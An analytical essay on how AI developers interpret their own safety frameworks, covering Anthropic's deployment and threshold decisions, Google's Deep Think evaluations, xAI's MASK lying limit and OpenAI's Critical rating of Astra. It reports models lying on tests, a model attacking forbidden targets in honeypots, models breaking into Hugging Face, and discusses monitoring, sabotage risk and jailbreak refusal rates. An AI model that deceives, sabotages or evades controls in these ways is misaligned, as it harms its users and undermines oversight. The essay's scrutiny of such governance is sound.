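
Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, giving access only to selected organisations. On the same day it published an assessment of the risk that the model would act against its developers' wishes. By then its launch partners had been using the model for weeks.

The rule in question is from version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. When Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model affects the report's analysis. The policy contains no definition of public deployment, and at least three readings are possible:

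- If it means that any member of the public can use the model, Mythos Preview was not publicly deployed in April, and Anthropic did not owe anyone a discussion.
- If it means any release outside the company, the duty began when the first partners got access, and Anthropic was weeks late.
- If it means the release that Anthropic announced on 7 April, which extended to about forty further organisations, the discussion was on time.

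The last reading best fits Anthropic's behaviour, since Anthropic cited this duty in the system card when explaining why it was publishing the assessment. It is also the hardest to justify in terms of risk, because the launch partners included companies whose software much of the internet depends on. If Mythos Preview had been inclined to sabotage, it could have done at least as much damage at those companies as at the organisations that came later.

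A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic may have drafted that passage while planning a general release and left it unchanged when it decided to restrict access. It does not appear to have said publicly which reading it used.

Even the timing is open to argument, because Anthropic promised to publish "when" it deploys and gave no number of days. For models in internal use, it has thirty days to publish a discussion, but that period starts only when Anthropic *determines* that a model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. It began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, 42 days before it published. It was late if it made such a determination before 8 March, but not if it made one afterwards or never made one.

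The policy sets no deadline for making the determination, so Anthropic controls when the thirty days begin, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have run out. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the rule applied at all, because Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, and "significant" could describe either the size of the risk or the size of the increase.

### Google and the model it had tested

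On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

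The Midas Project thought the jump clearly qualified and asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, which it said showed that it could launch the model safely. The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and the Midas Project concluded that the updated Deep Think had probably been running on this newer model. If so, people had used an untested or at least undocumented model for seven days, and Google's first reply was misleading.

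The score is weaker evidence than it looks. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles, and a model can improve greatly at puzzles without becoming much better at helping someone build a weapon. The comparison is also between a mode that reasons for longer and a model in ordinary use, so an earlier version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline.

But Google's commitment, as quoted, concerns performance in general, not only dangerous performance, so a rise of more than fifty percentage points is hard to dismiss. Google's first answer would not settle the matter even if it were true, because someone seeking dangerous help gets whatever the model can do with the extra reasoning, whether or not the underlying model is new. An evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro covers Deep Think only if the testers gave the model comparable time to reason or left a large enough margin for the difference.

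The second answer is better, because it at least concerns tests of the product Google was releasing. If Google ran suitable tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise in full, since the words Gallagher quotes require it to evaluate but don't require it to publish. Without knowing what the tests were or what they found, an outsider can't distinguish a careful assessment from a quick check that produced the expected answer. The underlying model also remains in dispute.

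### xAI and the limit on lying

xAI's rule is the most precise of the four. In its framework of August 2025, it set a limit on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies when a prompt gives it a reason to. If a model lies more than 50% of the time, xAI will not deploy it.

One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because it had built the model for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own, as coding models do, than for models that only talk.

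xAI's argument is not absurd. A benchmark that tests lying in conversation may reveal little about how a model behaves when it edits software. But if so, xAI needed some other check that the coding model would not mislead the people relying on it, and Gallagher does not mention one. Nor does Gallagher mention any exception for coding models in the framework, which xAI had finished only a week before.

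xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, which must be a slip, because the article also places it just below the limit on lying.) This release complied with the rule, but by a margin that may mean nothing. Suppose for illustration that a test consists of 1,000 independent questions and that a model's true rate of lying is 50%. The standard error of its score is then

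√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

A model with a true rate slightly above the limit could easily score 49% by chance. But the coding model scored 21.9 points over the limit, which is far too much to be due to chance.

The 49% score alone cannot show whether xAI adjusted the model until it just passed. Companies that do this often end up just under the limit, but so do some that don't. Even if xAI did push the score down, the effort might have made the model more honest, which is the purpose of the rule. The limit itself is a more serious problem, because a model that lies in nearly half of these tests is still very dishonest, and the danger is the same at 49% as at 51%.

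The clear number left no room to argue about whether 71.9 is more than 50, but it did not prevent a dispute about which models the number applied to.

### The company as interpreter of its own text

In each of these cases, the developer that wrote the rule also decided what it meant. Some of them have formal arrangements for this.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and can reject its recommendations. That person can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

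At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. Version 3.0 lists "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" among the officer's duties. The officer also approves deployments, so the person who decides what "publicly deploy" means is also one of the people whose decisions depend on that definition.

Somebody has to decide what disputed wording means, because no one who drafts a policy can foresee every kind of release. Anthropic's policy, for example, had no category for a model that only a few dozen chosen organisations could use. Naming an official to decide is better than leaving the matter vague, because staff then know whom to ask and who is responsible.

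A narrow interpretation can have the same effect as an amendment without going through the same steps. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy and must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but the officer alone can interpret the policy, and Anthropic has not committed to publishing those interpretations. To its credit, OpenAI did publish its interpretation of the rule on misalignment safeguards, but it did so in the system card for the model that benefited.

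In contract law, courts often resolve an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer. Some critics in effect want to apply the same rule to frameworks and hold a company to the stronger reading of any promise it left unclear. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to demonstrate that its model lacked autonomy, and Anthropic would have had to publish before its partners got access. The rule would encourage clear drafting, but a company could also protect itself by promising less, for example by replacing "will" with "may".

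Gallagher prefers that companies not write their own rules. In American accounting, a nonprofit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards that auditors apply to companies. A similar arrangement for AI could have settled whether early access counts as public deployment before anyone had a stake in the answer. Dean Ball, a critic of prescriptive rules whom Gallagher cites, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. His objection applies more strongly to writing a test of autonomy into law than to having an outside body define a term such as "public deployment".

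Even an outside interpreter would be deciding what the wording required, when the most important question is about risk. The table compares what the parties argued about with the question about risk that each rule was presumably meant to address.

| Developer | The argument | The question about risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Does "in conjunction with" limit when safeguards are due? | Could the model defeat the company's own controls while working inside it? |
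| Anthropic | Were the launch partners part of a public deployment? | How does a more capable model change the risk of sabotage, and can outsiders check the answer? |
| Google | Was Deep Think running on Gemini 3 Pro? | Could the updated mode give dangerous help that the earlier tests missed? |
| xAI | Does the limit cover coding models? | Would the model deceive the people who use or supervise it? |

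A company could win every argument in the middle column and still have a dangerous model. The critics are partly responsible for the focus on wording, though they have little choice, because they can read a published clause but cannot test an unreleased model or attend a Safety Advisory Group meeting.

### Evasion, poor drafting or a step of little value?

A company's choice of a favorable reading is weak evidence of evasion, because an honest company that believes it complied will also defend itself. Disputes are also a biased sample, because nobody complains when a company in doubt takes the stricter option. OpenAI did this when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure that the model was. Better evidence is whether the text was unclear before the ambiguity became useful to the company, and whether the company investigated the danger anyway.

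By this standard xAI has the weakest defence. If Gallagher's account is right, the rule was a week old, the number was clear, and xAI could easily have added an exception for coding models if it had intended one. As far as the account goes, the company then released the model without assessing its honesty another way. This looks like evasion, although a fuller explanation from xAI could change that judgement.

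Anthropic's case is mainly one of poor drafting, and the missing step would probably have changed little. Publishing in March would have given outsiders a few more weeks to challenge the risk assessment while only a small group had access to the model, but it probably wouldn't have changed who received it. There is some merit to the argument that a company that gets the easy parts of its policy wrong, such as defining a term and publishing on time, is unlikely to get the hard parts right. But Anthropic's late tests in 2024 suggest that staff sometimes miss an easy step because they are busy with a hard one, so an observer can't infer much about their judgment from a missed date.

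Anthropic's control over its thirty-day deadline is more worrying than the missed weeks. The effect in April may have been small, but the same gap would apply to a model whose internal use posed a serious risk.

Google's case does not yet fit any of these labels. If its additional tests were thorough and came before the launch, Google did what mattered but explained it badly. If they were superficial, Google used the name "Gemini 3 Pro" to avoid finding out what a much stronger system could do. Google could settle most of this by publishing the tests' dates and results.

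Poor drafting explains why there was a dispute over OpenAI's framework, and Stein-Perlman's review is good evidence that the confusion was genuine. But poor drafting does not explain why the company gave itself the benefit of the doubt on autonomy, an ability it admitted it could not measure properly. The safeguards in question mattered because they were meant to stop a capable model from getting around the company's controls. In the system card, OpenAI recognised this danger and said it was speeding up its work on monitoring and on tests of autonomy. It could have limited the model's internal use until that work was further along. This would have slowed the company somewhat, but the meaning of "in conjunction with" would have mattered much less.

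## How do companies decide that a model has or has not crossed a danger threshold?

The argument over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex arose only because OpenAI had already treated the model as High. The decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold usually matters more than how clearly a company has written its commitments, because a company that finds its model below every threshold has to apply few of the stronger safeguards.

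### Lacking an ability and failing to show one

It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A single working exploit for an unknown software flaw proves that the model can write one, even if it fails in later tests. A model that fails may be incapable, but it may also have been unlucky, refused to try, or lacked a tool that a real attacker would give it.

Bad luck is the easiest of these to deal with. Suppose a model fails a task in ten independent attempts. At 95% confidence, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, testers need about 300 failures in a row. But if the prompts are poor or tools are missing, they can record 300 failures and still underestimate what the model can do.

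Refusals can mislead testers too. On one biology test in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time. According to OpenAI, this explained an apparent dip in its score. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under that rule, a model that answers 45 out of 100 questions correctly and refuses 30 scores 75. This probably overstates the model's knowledge, but it is the safer error if the aim is to rule out a danger.

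After testing, a company may have seen the dangerous ability, have good reason to think the model lacks it, or not know. A framework's strictness depends largely on what the company must do when it doesn't know. In that case, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. A company is plainly box-ticking if it instead concludes that the model lacks the ability because tests found no evidence of it.

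### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold in its policy. It applied the higher safeguards that the policy attached to that threshold, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, wrote in February 2026 that the company had acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months after acting, and after much work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

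Anthropic's decision to add safeguards against a danger it could not demonstrate is good evidence of judgment. A company that wanted a convenient answer could have pointed to the lack of proof. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic had to pay to run them, and because they sometimes block harmless requests, it also had to handle customers' complaints and decide who deserved an exemption.

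Shortly beforehand, however, on 14 May 2025, the company had made the standard easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had believed the company was aiming for protection against its own technically skilled staff, which was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic's stated reason was that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards) than through theft. The reasoning is fairly convincing for this threat, but the timing suggests that Anthropic also wanted a standard it could meet.

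### Opus 4.6 and the limits of testing

Nine months later, Anthropic reached the opposite finding on a less certain basis. The threshold, called AI R&D-4, was the point at which a model could do an entry-level AI researcher's whole job. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

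On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An entry-level researcher does many things that are hard to test, such as noticing that an experiment is not worth running. The existing tests were also becoming too easy. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the best of them had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too high for the results to be informative.

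Anthropic argued, partly from survey evidence, that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned the survey evidence, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. Fifty assistants that each do half of a researcher's job might change a laboratory's pace more than one full replacement, yet none of them would cross a threshold based on replacement.

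Although Anthropic maintained that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, it did much of what crossing it would have required. It published a sabotage risk report for the model, which deals with the chance that the model will secretly undermine the work it is doing. Anthropic had promised when it launched Opus 4.5 to write such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable.

This was a sensible way to handle doubt, because the analysis matters more than the label for the risk itself. But it departed from the approach of May 2025. Anthropic's own policy pointed toward treating Opus 4.6 as past the threshold if the company could not confidently rule the ability out, and the company did not explain on its policy page why a subjective assessment was enough this time. Outsiders can check a benchmark score, at least in principle, but they have little way to check a company's overall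 impression of its own model.

### What counts as double the pace?

Two weeks after that finding, Anthropic replaced its research thresholds with a new one, which it then revised in April and July. The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. Or the pace of AI progress might accelerate dramatically because AI is automating the research. For dramatic acceleration, several conditions must hold:

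- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The rate is also double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

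"Double the rate" means two years' worth of progress in one year. Anthropic gives an example in which, in a normal year, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective compute

The answer is 81 and not 18 because the growth compounds. Two normal years multiply effective compute by nine and then by nine again.

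This standard is demanding because, if computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3). Algorithmic progress must therefore run at three times its normal rate to double the overall rate. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The standard is also hard to apply near the threshold. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had reached 1.97 times the baseline rate by July 2026. In the example, that rate would produce about 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold, a difference probably smaller than the error in any such measurement.

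The July revision excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and that AI keeps it at the usual ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the trend might continue without ever accelerating. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits has "proven difficult to operationalize".

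The revision made the threshold harder to cross when Anthropic was getting close to it, but four months later Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold. The revision would look suspicious if Anthropic had instead said it was still below.

### The declaration of November 2026

In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November ahead of its planned sale of shares, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its determination eight days later was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress,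 not on what it had observed from current models.

One day before the final version, Anthropic published a system card in which it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two documents are compatible because the card concerns one model, and a company can expect a doubling that none of its existing models has yet produced.

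Relying on expectations makes sense here, because a new model's scores show that research has sped up only after the faster research has taken place. In August Anthropic had used leading indicators (early signs of where the trend is heading) to estimate the acceleration at less than a factor of two. If it had waited for the benchmarks to confirm a doubling, it would have decided on safeguards some months too late.

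Outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not share them because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said it had made to avoid speeding up other developers.

What the declaration triggered depends on several parts of version 3.4:

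| Part of the policy | Consequence of meeting the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own plans | Ambitious security research, near-complete logging of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, and Risk Reports on all of these |
| Recommendations for the whole industry | A strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states, and malicious insiders, could not use the models for catastrophe; Anthropic does not commit to meeting this alone |
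| Compulsory outside review | Required if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and Anthropic has redacted the report heavily |
| Delay | Required only in certain situations that depend on competitors |

Anthropic's list of its own plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and related documents, according to a footnote. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the consequence at this threshold as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Meeting the threshold added no new item to the list, and Anthropic was already pursuing those goals. It had launched the security research by April, and it met the goal on internal attacks in October.

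The rule on outside review has a gap. It applies when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, but the company's November conclusion was about the future and did not name any model that had. Read literally, the rule therefore did not require an outside review of the next Risk Report, although the summary of Anthropic's plans mentions one. Anthropic had already invited METR to review earlier reports, so the gap may not matter in practice.

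Anthropic's rules on delay depend on its competitors. If the company has developed or will imminently develop such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. Neither rule covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and none is clearly safe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that situation, but it has not promised to.

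So the declaration did not trigger an automatic pause or a new deadline. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow. It has to publish a Risk Report at least every six months, and the last had appeared in mid-August, so the next was already due by mid-February 2027.

### OpenAI's ratings, from High to Critical

OpenAI designed its tests for the High rating in cybersecurity mainly to rule models out. It studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI chose a benchmark for each skill. It can rate a model below High if the model fails any of them, because a serious attacker needs all three skills, but a model that passes every benchmark might still fall short against a well-defended target.

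Low scores can rule out a dangerous capability only if each benchmark is easier than the real skill. To test for consistency, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, which measures whether a model can break into web applications. A model could do badly on web applications and still be dangerous to operating systems, so a low score wouldn't show that it was safe.

The difference between models rated above and below a threshold can also be small. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. That model scored 87% on CVE-Bench, and its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The company's leaders also looked at other evidence, so this benchmark may not have decided the rating, but it gives little reason to put the two models on opposite sides of the High threshold.

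When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three benchmarks in February 2026, OpenAI treated doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold as a reason for more protection, much as Anthropic had in May 2025. The exception was the disputed safeguards against misalignment.

In July, OpenAI said much less about a different model, although it had much stronger evidence about it. After GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thought OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked if the incident did not qualify. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

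On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and that its upcoming model Astra had played no part in the break-in. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical. These statements imply that the unreleased model from July was not Critical, but neither announcement gives the reasons. A successful attack on a real company is better evidence than a benchmark, so OpenAI should have had to explain why the model did not meet the Critical threshold. It may have had a good explanation, for instance that the flaws were not severe enough or that the target was not as well defended as the definition requires.

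Astra is a much clearer case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

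Experts then tried the model on harder targets. It built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. This was close to the deep access that Tyler Johnston had suggested in July might be necessary for a Critical rating. This time OpenAI had working attacks as evidence of danger, so it did not have to infer the danger from being unable to rule it out.

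A company that was only completing steps could have stopped testing after the perfect score or, less honestly, dismissed the score as contaminated. This company built a new test to find out whether contamination explained the score, which suggests it was not just completing steps.

### What the Critical rating required

According to the wording Nolan quotes, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards. This gives the company considerable discretion, because it writes the standards itself. It can resume development once it has done so, although it must have the safeguards in place before release.

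The order of events shows how OpenAI applied this:

- After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to improve isolation and monitoring. It then continued smaller work under stricter controls.
- On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.
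- On 28 August it restarted the large training run that it had held back, once the new requirements were in place.
- On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, and on 3 September it released the model.

OpenAI never announced a complete halt, and the framework did not clearly require one, because OpenAI assigned the Critical rating only after setting its new requirements. The condition for resuming development had apparently already been met by the time the rule applied. But in February OpenAI had treated a model as High because it could not rule High out. In August it could not rule out Critical, yet it took 25 days to assign that rating. OpenAI paused only part of the work on Astra, but if it had applied February's reasoning on 7 August, the framework would have called for it to halt all development of the model until it had specified the new standards.

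The partial pause may have been adequate. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's actions and written reasoning whenever it was used as an agent, including during training, with a security response that could interrupt risky activity. These controls probably mattered more for containing the danger than the date of the formal rating.

To release Astra, OpenAI had to protect against people misusing it and against the model acting without authorisation. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore still got past the model's own refusals, leaving the other layers of protection to stop it. In a set of honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to cheat, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56% of cases and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but as with a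 failed test of ability, the test may simply not have brought out the behaviour.

OpenAI made the release decision itself, concluding that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm." In the system card, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, though it limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

The rating also covers only part of what went wrong in July. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI did test Astra for unauthorised behaviour, but as part of its cybersecurity work and without a threshold that the model could cross.

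### The pressure to say no

Karnofsky has given an insider's account of these decisions at Anthropic before version 3.0 of its policy. The policy would have required defences against state-backed attackers if the company had declared that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, for more advanced weapons work or dramatic acceleration of research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the defences in the time available without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much.

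Karnofsky wrote that this created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wished it were not there.

This testimony is valuable because companies rarely admit that their risk assessments are under strain. But the speaker was arguing for a policy without those automatic consequences, and so had a reason to emphasise the strain. The claim that no unreasonable call resulted is harder to assess. Pressure affects close calls, where either answer is reasonable on its own, and seldom makes a careful person say something absurd. Suppose a company faces five independent close calls, each equally likely to go either way. The chance that all five go in the company's favour is 1 in 32, so such a run would suggest bias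 even if nobody could fault any single decision.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reached several findings that went against their own interests, so the public decisions are not a run of favorable findings. The finding on Opus 4.6 best fits Karnofsky's description, because the evidence was subjective and Anthropic concluded that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold. But that threshold did not carry the heavy consequences of the higher ones, and Anthropic wrote the sabotage report anyway, so the pressure was probably weaker in that case.

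Karnofsky's remedy was to separate the finding that a model has crossed a threshold from the penalty for crossing it, on the theory that people assess risk more honestly when an unwelcome answer does not force a shutdown. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026, nine months after it removed the automatic consequences, is some evidence for this. The company announced that it had met a threshold much like one that Karnofsky had said would be extremely damaging to cross. Critics can use the same event to argue that the threshold no longer has any effect, because the company became willing to say it had crossed the threshold once doing so had almost no consequences. Both can be right, and whether the change was worthwhile depends on what Anthropic does with the finding.

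A company that is honest about a threshold may still fail to follow its evidence elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, at several points in the August report, Anthropic concedes a version of an objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged.

### Which decisions cost the company something?

A costly decision is better evidence of judgment than a free one, and the costs of these decisions varied widely.

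| Decision | Main basis | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | It could not show that the risk was low | Classifiers, blocked customers and staff time |
| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, February 2026 | The model passed three benchmarks | Extra protection against misuse |
| Anthropic finds Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4, February 2026 | Partly subjective assessments | A sabotage report |
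| OpenAI rates Astra Critical, September 2026 | Working attacks on well-protected software | Paused and delayed training, a later release and restricted access |
| Anthropic declares the research threshold met, November 2026 | Forecasts | Little beyond existing plans |

OpenAI gave up the most over Astra. It held back its most valuable kind of work and warned users that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. Part of that loss came from the Hugging Face incident rather than the framework, since the two-week pause began before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI would have been under pressure to stop some training even without a framework, because one of its own tests had led to an attack on another company.

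The November declaration could have helped Anthropic. A warning that AI is speeding up the company's research may sound to investors like good news about its products, and securities law gives a company reason to disclose a risk before it sells shares. The declaration is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than a delayed release would be, though this doesn't show that it was insincere.

With one partial exception, each time a company found that a model had or might have crossed a threshold, it could already handle the consequences as it understood them. Anthropic had its classifiers ready in May 2025, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical two days before releasing it. The thresholds may have worked, with the prospect of crossing them leading companies to build safeguards in time. Karnofsky believes this happened with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. Another possible explanation is that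 companies delay an unwelcome finding until they can handle its consequences.

The exception is OpenAI's announcement of 7 August, which it made within a day of reaching its conclusion, while some of its work on Astra did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days later. It said that it had delayed parts of the release but not by how much, so it is unclear how far the finding set the company back.

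## Have revisions replaced firm commitments with process steps?

Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 had few consequences because the company had rewritten its policy nine months earlier. Before the rewrite, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but since then it has mainly promised to publish documents about the risk. The rewrite was the largest of eight revisions since 2023, and in several of the others Anthropic also replaced a fixed requirement with a procedure.

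A change like that makes box-ticking easier. A company that has promised to keep risk below some level may one day have to keep a product off the market, while a company that has promised a report can always write one. But a fixed requirement can also be a bad one, and dropping it may be good judgment. Four questions help to separate the cases:

- When did the company make the change?
- Does its stated reason hold up?
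- Can outsiders check whether it keeps the new commitment?
- Was the old commitment about to cost it something?

The question about cost is the most informative, but it isn't decisive, because people often discover a rule's flaws only when they have to apply it. A careful company will therefore sometimes drop a rule at the same point as a careless one.

The table compares the main clauses. Most of the reasons come from the changelog that Anthropic attaches to version 3.4.

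| Version and subject | Old text | New text | Anthropic's reason | What outsiders can still check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, tests | Named tests with set pass marks | An argument that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict | The argument, but not against a pass mark set in advance |
| 2.0, elicitation | Spend 1% of compute on it | Match the effort of a realistic attacker | Specific methods go out of date | Whatever the company chooses to describe |
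| 2.0, safety margin | A sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts | Nobody can yet say with confidence how big the buffer should be | Whether the forecasts come true, if Anthropic publishes them |
| 2.0, autonomy | Reaching the threshold brings stronger safeguards | Reaching it brings more testing and faster preparation | This level of ability does not warrant the safeguards | Whether Anthropic reports reaching it |
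| 2.1, next level | Define the next level's tests by the time models reach the current level | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Whether new thresholds appear |
| 2.2, insiders | The security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state | The weapons threat comes mainly from jailbreaks | Almost nothing, before or after |
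| 3.0, pausing | No training or deployment unless safeguards keep risk acceptable | Risk Reports, a Roadmap, and delays that depend on competitors | Stopping alone could put less careful developers in front | Whether the documents appear, and how good they are |
| 3.0, theft by states | Defences required once AI dramatically speeds up research | A recommendation to the whole industry | One company may be unable to achieve this alone | Whether Risk Reports admit the gap |
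| 3.2, outside review | Required only for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models | The Trust can also request a review, and must approve the reviewers | None given | Reviews that Anthropic makes public |
| 3.4, staff access | All regular-clearance staff see the unredacted report | At least 200 employees see it; regular-clearance staff get a lightly redacted one | Some material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company | Nothing directly |

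### Fixed tests give way to an argument

Anthropic's first policy contained numerical requirements that an outsider could in principle have checked, and in October 2024 the company removed most of them. The timing looks bad because the requirements were already binding, and Anthropic had just found that it had not fully kept several of them.

Anthropic's reasons for the changes are more defensible than the timing. The old rules were easy to audit but only loosely related to the danger. For example, a team could have used the whole 1% budget for elicitation on poor prompts without learning what the model could do. The new rules are more closely related to the danger but very hard to audit. Testers are now supposed to match a realistic attacker's effort, and only people inside the company can tell whether they have.

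The change to the autonomy threshold probably mattered more. Under the first policy, a model that reached the threshold would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic changed it to a checkpoint that leads to further tests, explaining that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. A model would have reached the old threshold fairly soon. By February 2026, the company was struggling to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher, which takes more ability than the old threshold required. But by then it had already applied ASL-3 safeguards to its strongest model because of the weapons threat, so the revision delayed those safeguards for that kind of model by about seven months at most.

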